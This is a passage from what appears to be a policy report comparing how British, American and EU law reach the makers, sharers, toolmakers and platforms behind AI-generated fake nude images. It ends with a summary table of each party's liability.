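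Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with one another, which leaves a gap for some chatbots. According to Ofcom, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. A service whose chatbot can generate pornography must keep children from seeing it, but the Act's duties on illegal content apply only if users can share the result with each other or the chatbot found it by searching. Those duties therefore apply to a fake nude that Grok posts in a thread on X, but not to the same image when the standalone app shows it to one person.

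This result is strange if the aim is to hold the most capable party responsible, because the company that makes the image has more control than the platform where it appears. Parliament wrote the Act for sites that carry other people's content, before chatbots that make their own content posed this problem.

The government has promised to close the gap. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the Crime and Policing Bill would ban undressing apps and that officials were working on chatbots, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Digital Watch describes a wider package in which platforms would automatically block copies of a reported image, and internet providers would receive guidance on blocking sites that refuse to comply. By October, both Britain and the United States required platforms to remove fake intimate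 images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues. EU law sets no such deadline.

Blocking sites would cut off access to them, which the EU ban has not yet done, though people can get around a block with a virtual private network. Ofcom can already ask a court to order broadband companies to block a service, but it says the legal bar is high and that it won't do this routinely because of the effect on free expression.

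### The United States

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, focuses on publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real pictures. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

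The Act doesn't ban making a fake nude and keeping it, and it doesn't require the seller of an undressing tool to install a filter. It also leaves victims to find the images themselves, so a woman whose picture spreads through private chats may never know what to report.

Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. Cuevas and Ribeiro found in 2026 that new US regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums. This is unsurprising, because the people who run and use such forums are the least likely to respond to a removal request. The law is most likely to work on large platforms, which have a US address and a reputation to protect, but the forum data don't measure its effect there.

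A supplier's decision had a more visible effect. MrDeepFakes, the largest site of its kind, closed in the same month that the Act became law. In a farewell notice, its operators blamed the closure on a critical service provider that had withdrawn its support. In both this case and Civitai's ban on models of real people, a business partner brought about within days a change that legislation had not.

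Most states punish sharing sexual deepfakes, and some also hold people earlier in the supply chain responsible. Since January 2026, California has let victims sue people who knowingly help to make or distribute such images, which can include a company that keeps providing services to an undressing site after a prosecutor has warned it. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites under an ordinary law against unfair business practices, and several of the sites went offline or blocked Californian visitors.

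Suing the toolmaker remains difficult for two reasons. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of material that someone else provided. This protection fits a site that hosts users' adapters well, but it fits an image generator badly because the company's own model drew the picture. No high court has settled whether it covers image generators. Toolmakers can also argue, as X did, that the user's crime, not their product, caused the harm, and courts take the legal form of that argument seriously.

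The cases against xAI and SpaceX may test both defences, though Virginia and Oregon's consumer protection claims avoid much of the argument. If the states win, American providers will have a reason to install safeguards even if no statute requires them. That incentive would apply to companies with assets in the United States, but the operators of most undressing sites would have little to fear.

### Which party each law reaches

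| Party | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who makes a fake nude and keeps it | Mostly exempt from the AI Act; national criminal law varies | Commits a crime, as does anyone who requests one | Outside the Take It Down Act; state law varies |
| Person who shares it | National criminal law, which every member state must have by June 2027 | Commits a crime | Commits a federal crime |
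| Undressing service | Illegal without reliable proof of the depicted person's consent | Government announced a ban in January 2026 | No federal ban; cities and states sue under general laws |
| Provider of a general editor | Liable if abuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Chatbots partly outside the Online Safety Act | Lawsuits pending; Section 230 defence untested |
| Developer of an open model | Unclear; depends on how easily people can misuse it and whether it counts as a system | No specific duty under the Online Safety Act | No specific federal duty |
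| Person who removes an open model's safeguards | Answers for the result as a new provider | Liable for any images they create | Liable for any images they publish |
| Host of models and apps | Unclear under the ban; some duties under the Digital Services Act | Depends on whether users share content there | Probably protected for other people's files |
| Social platform | Digital Services Act, with no fixed removal deadline | Must remove images within 48 hours | Must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request |
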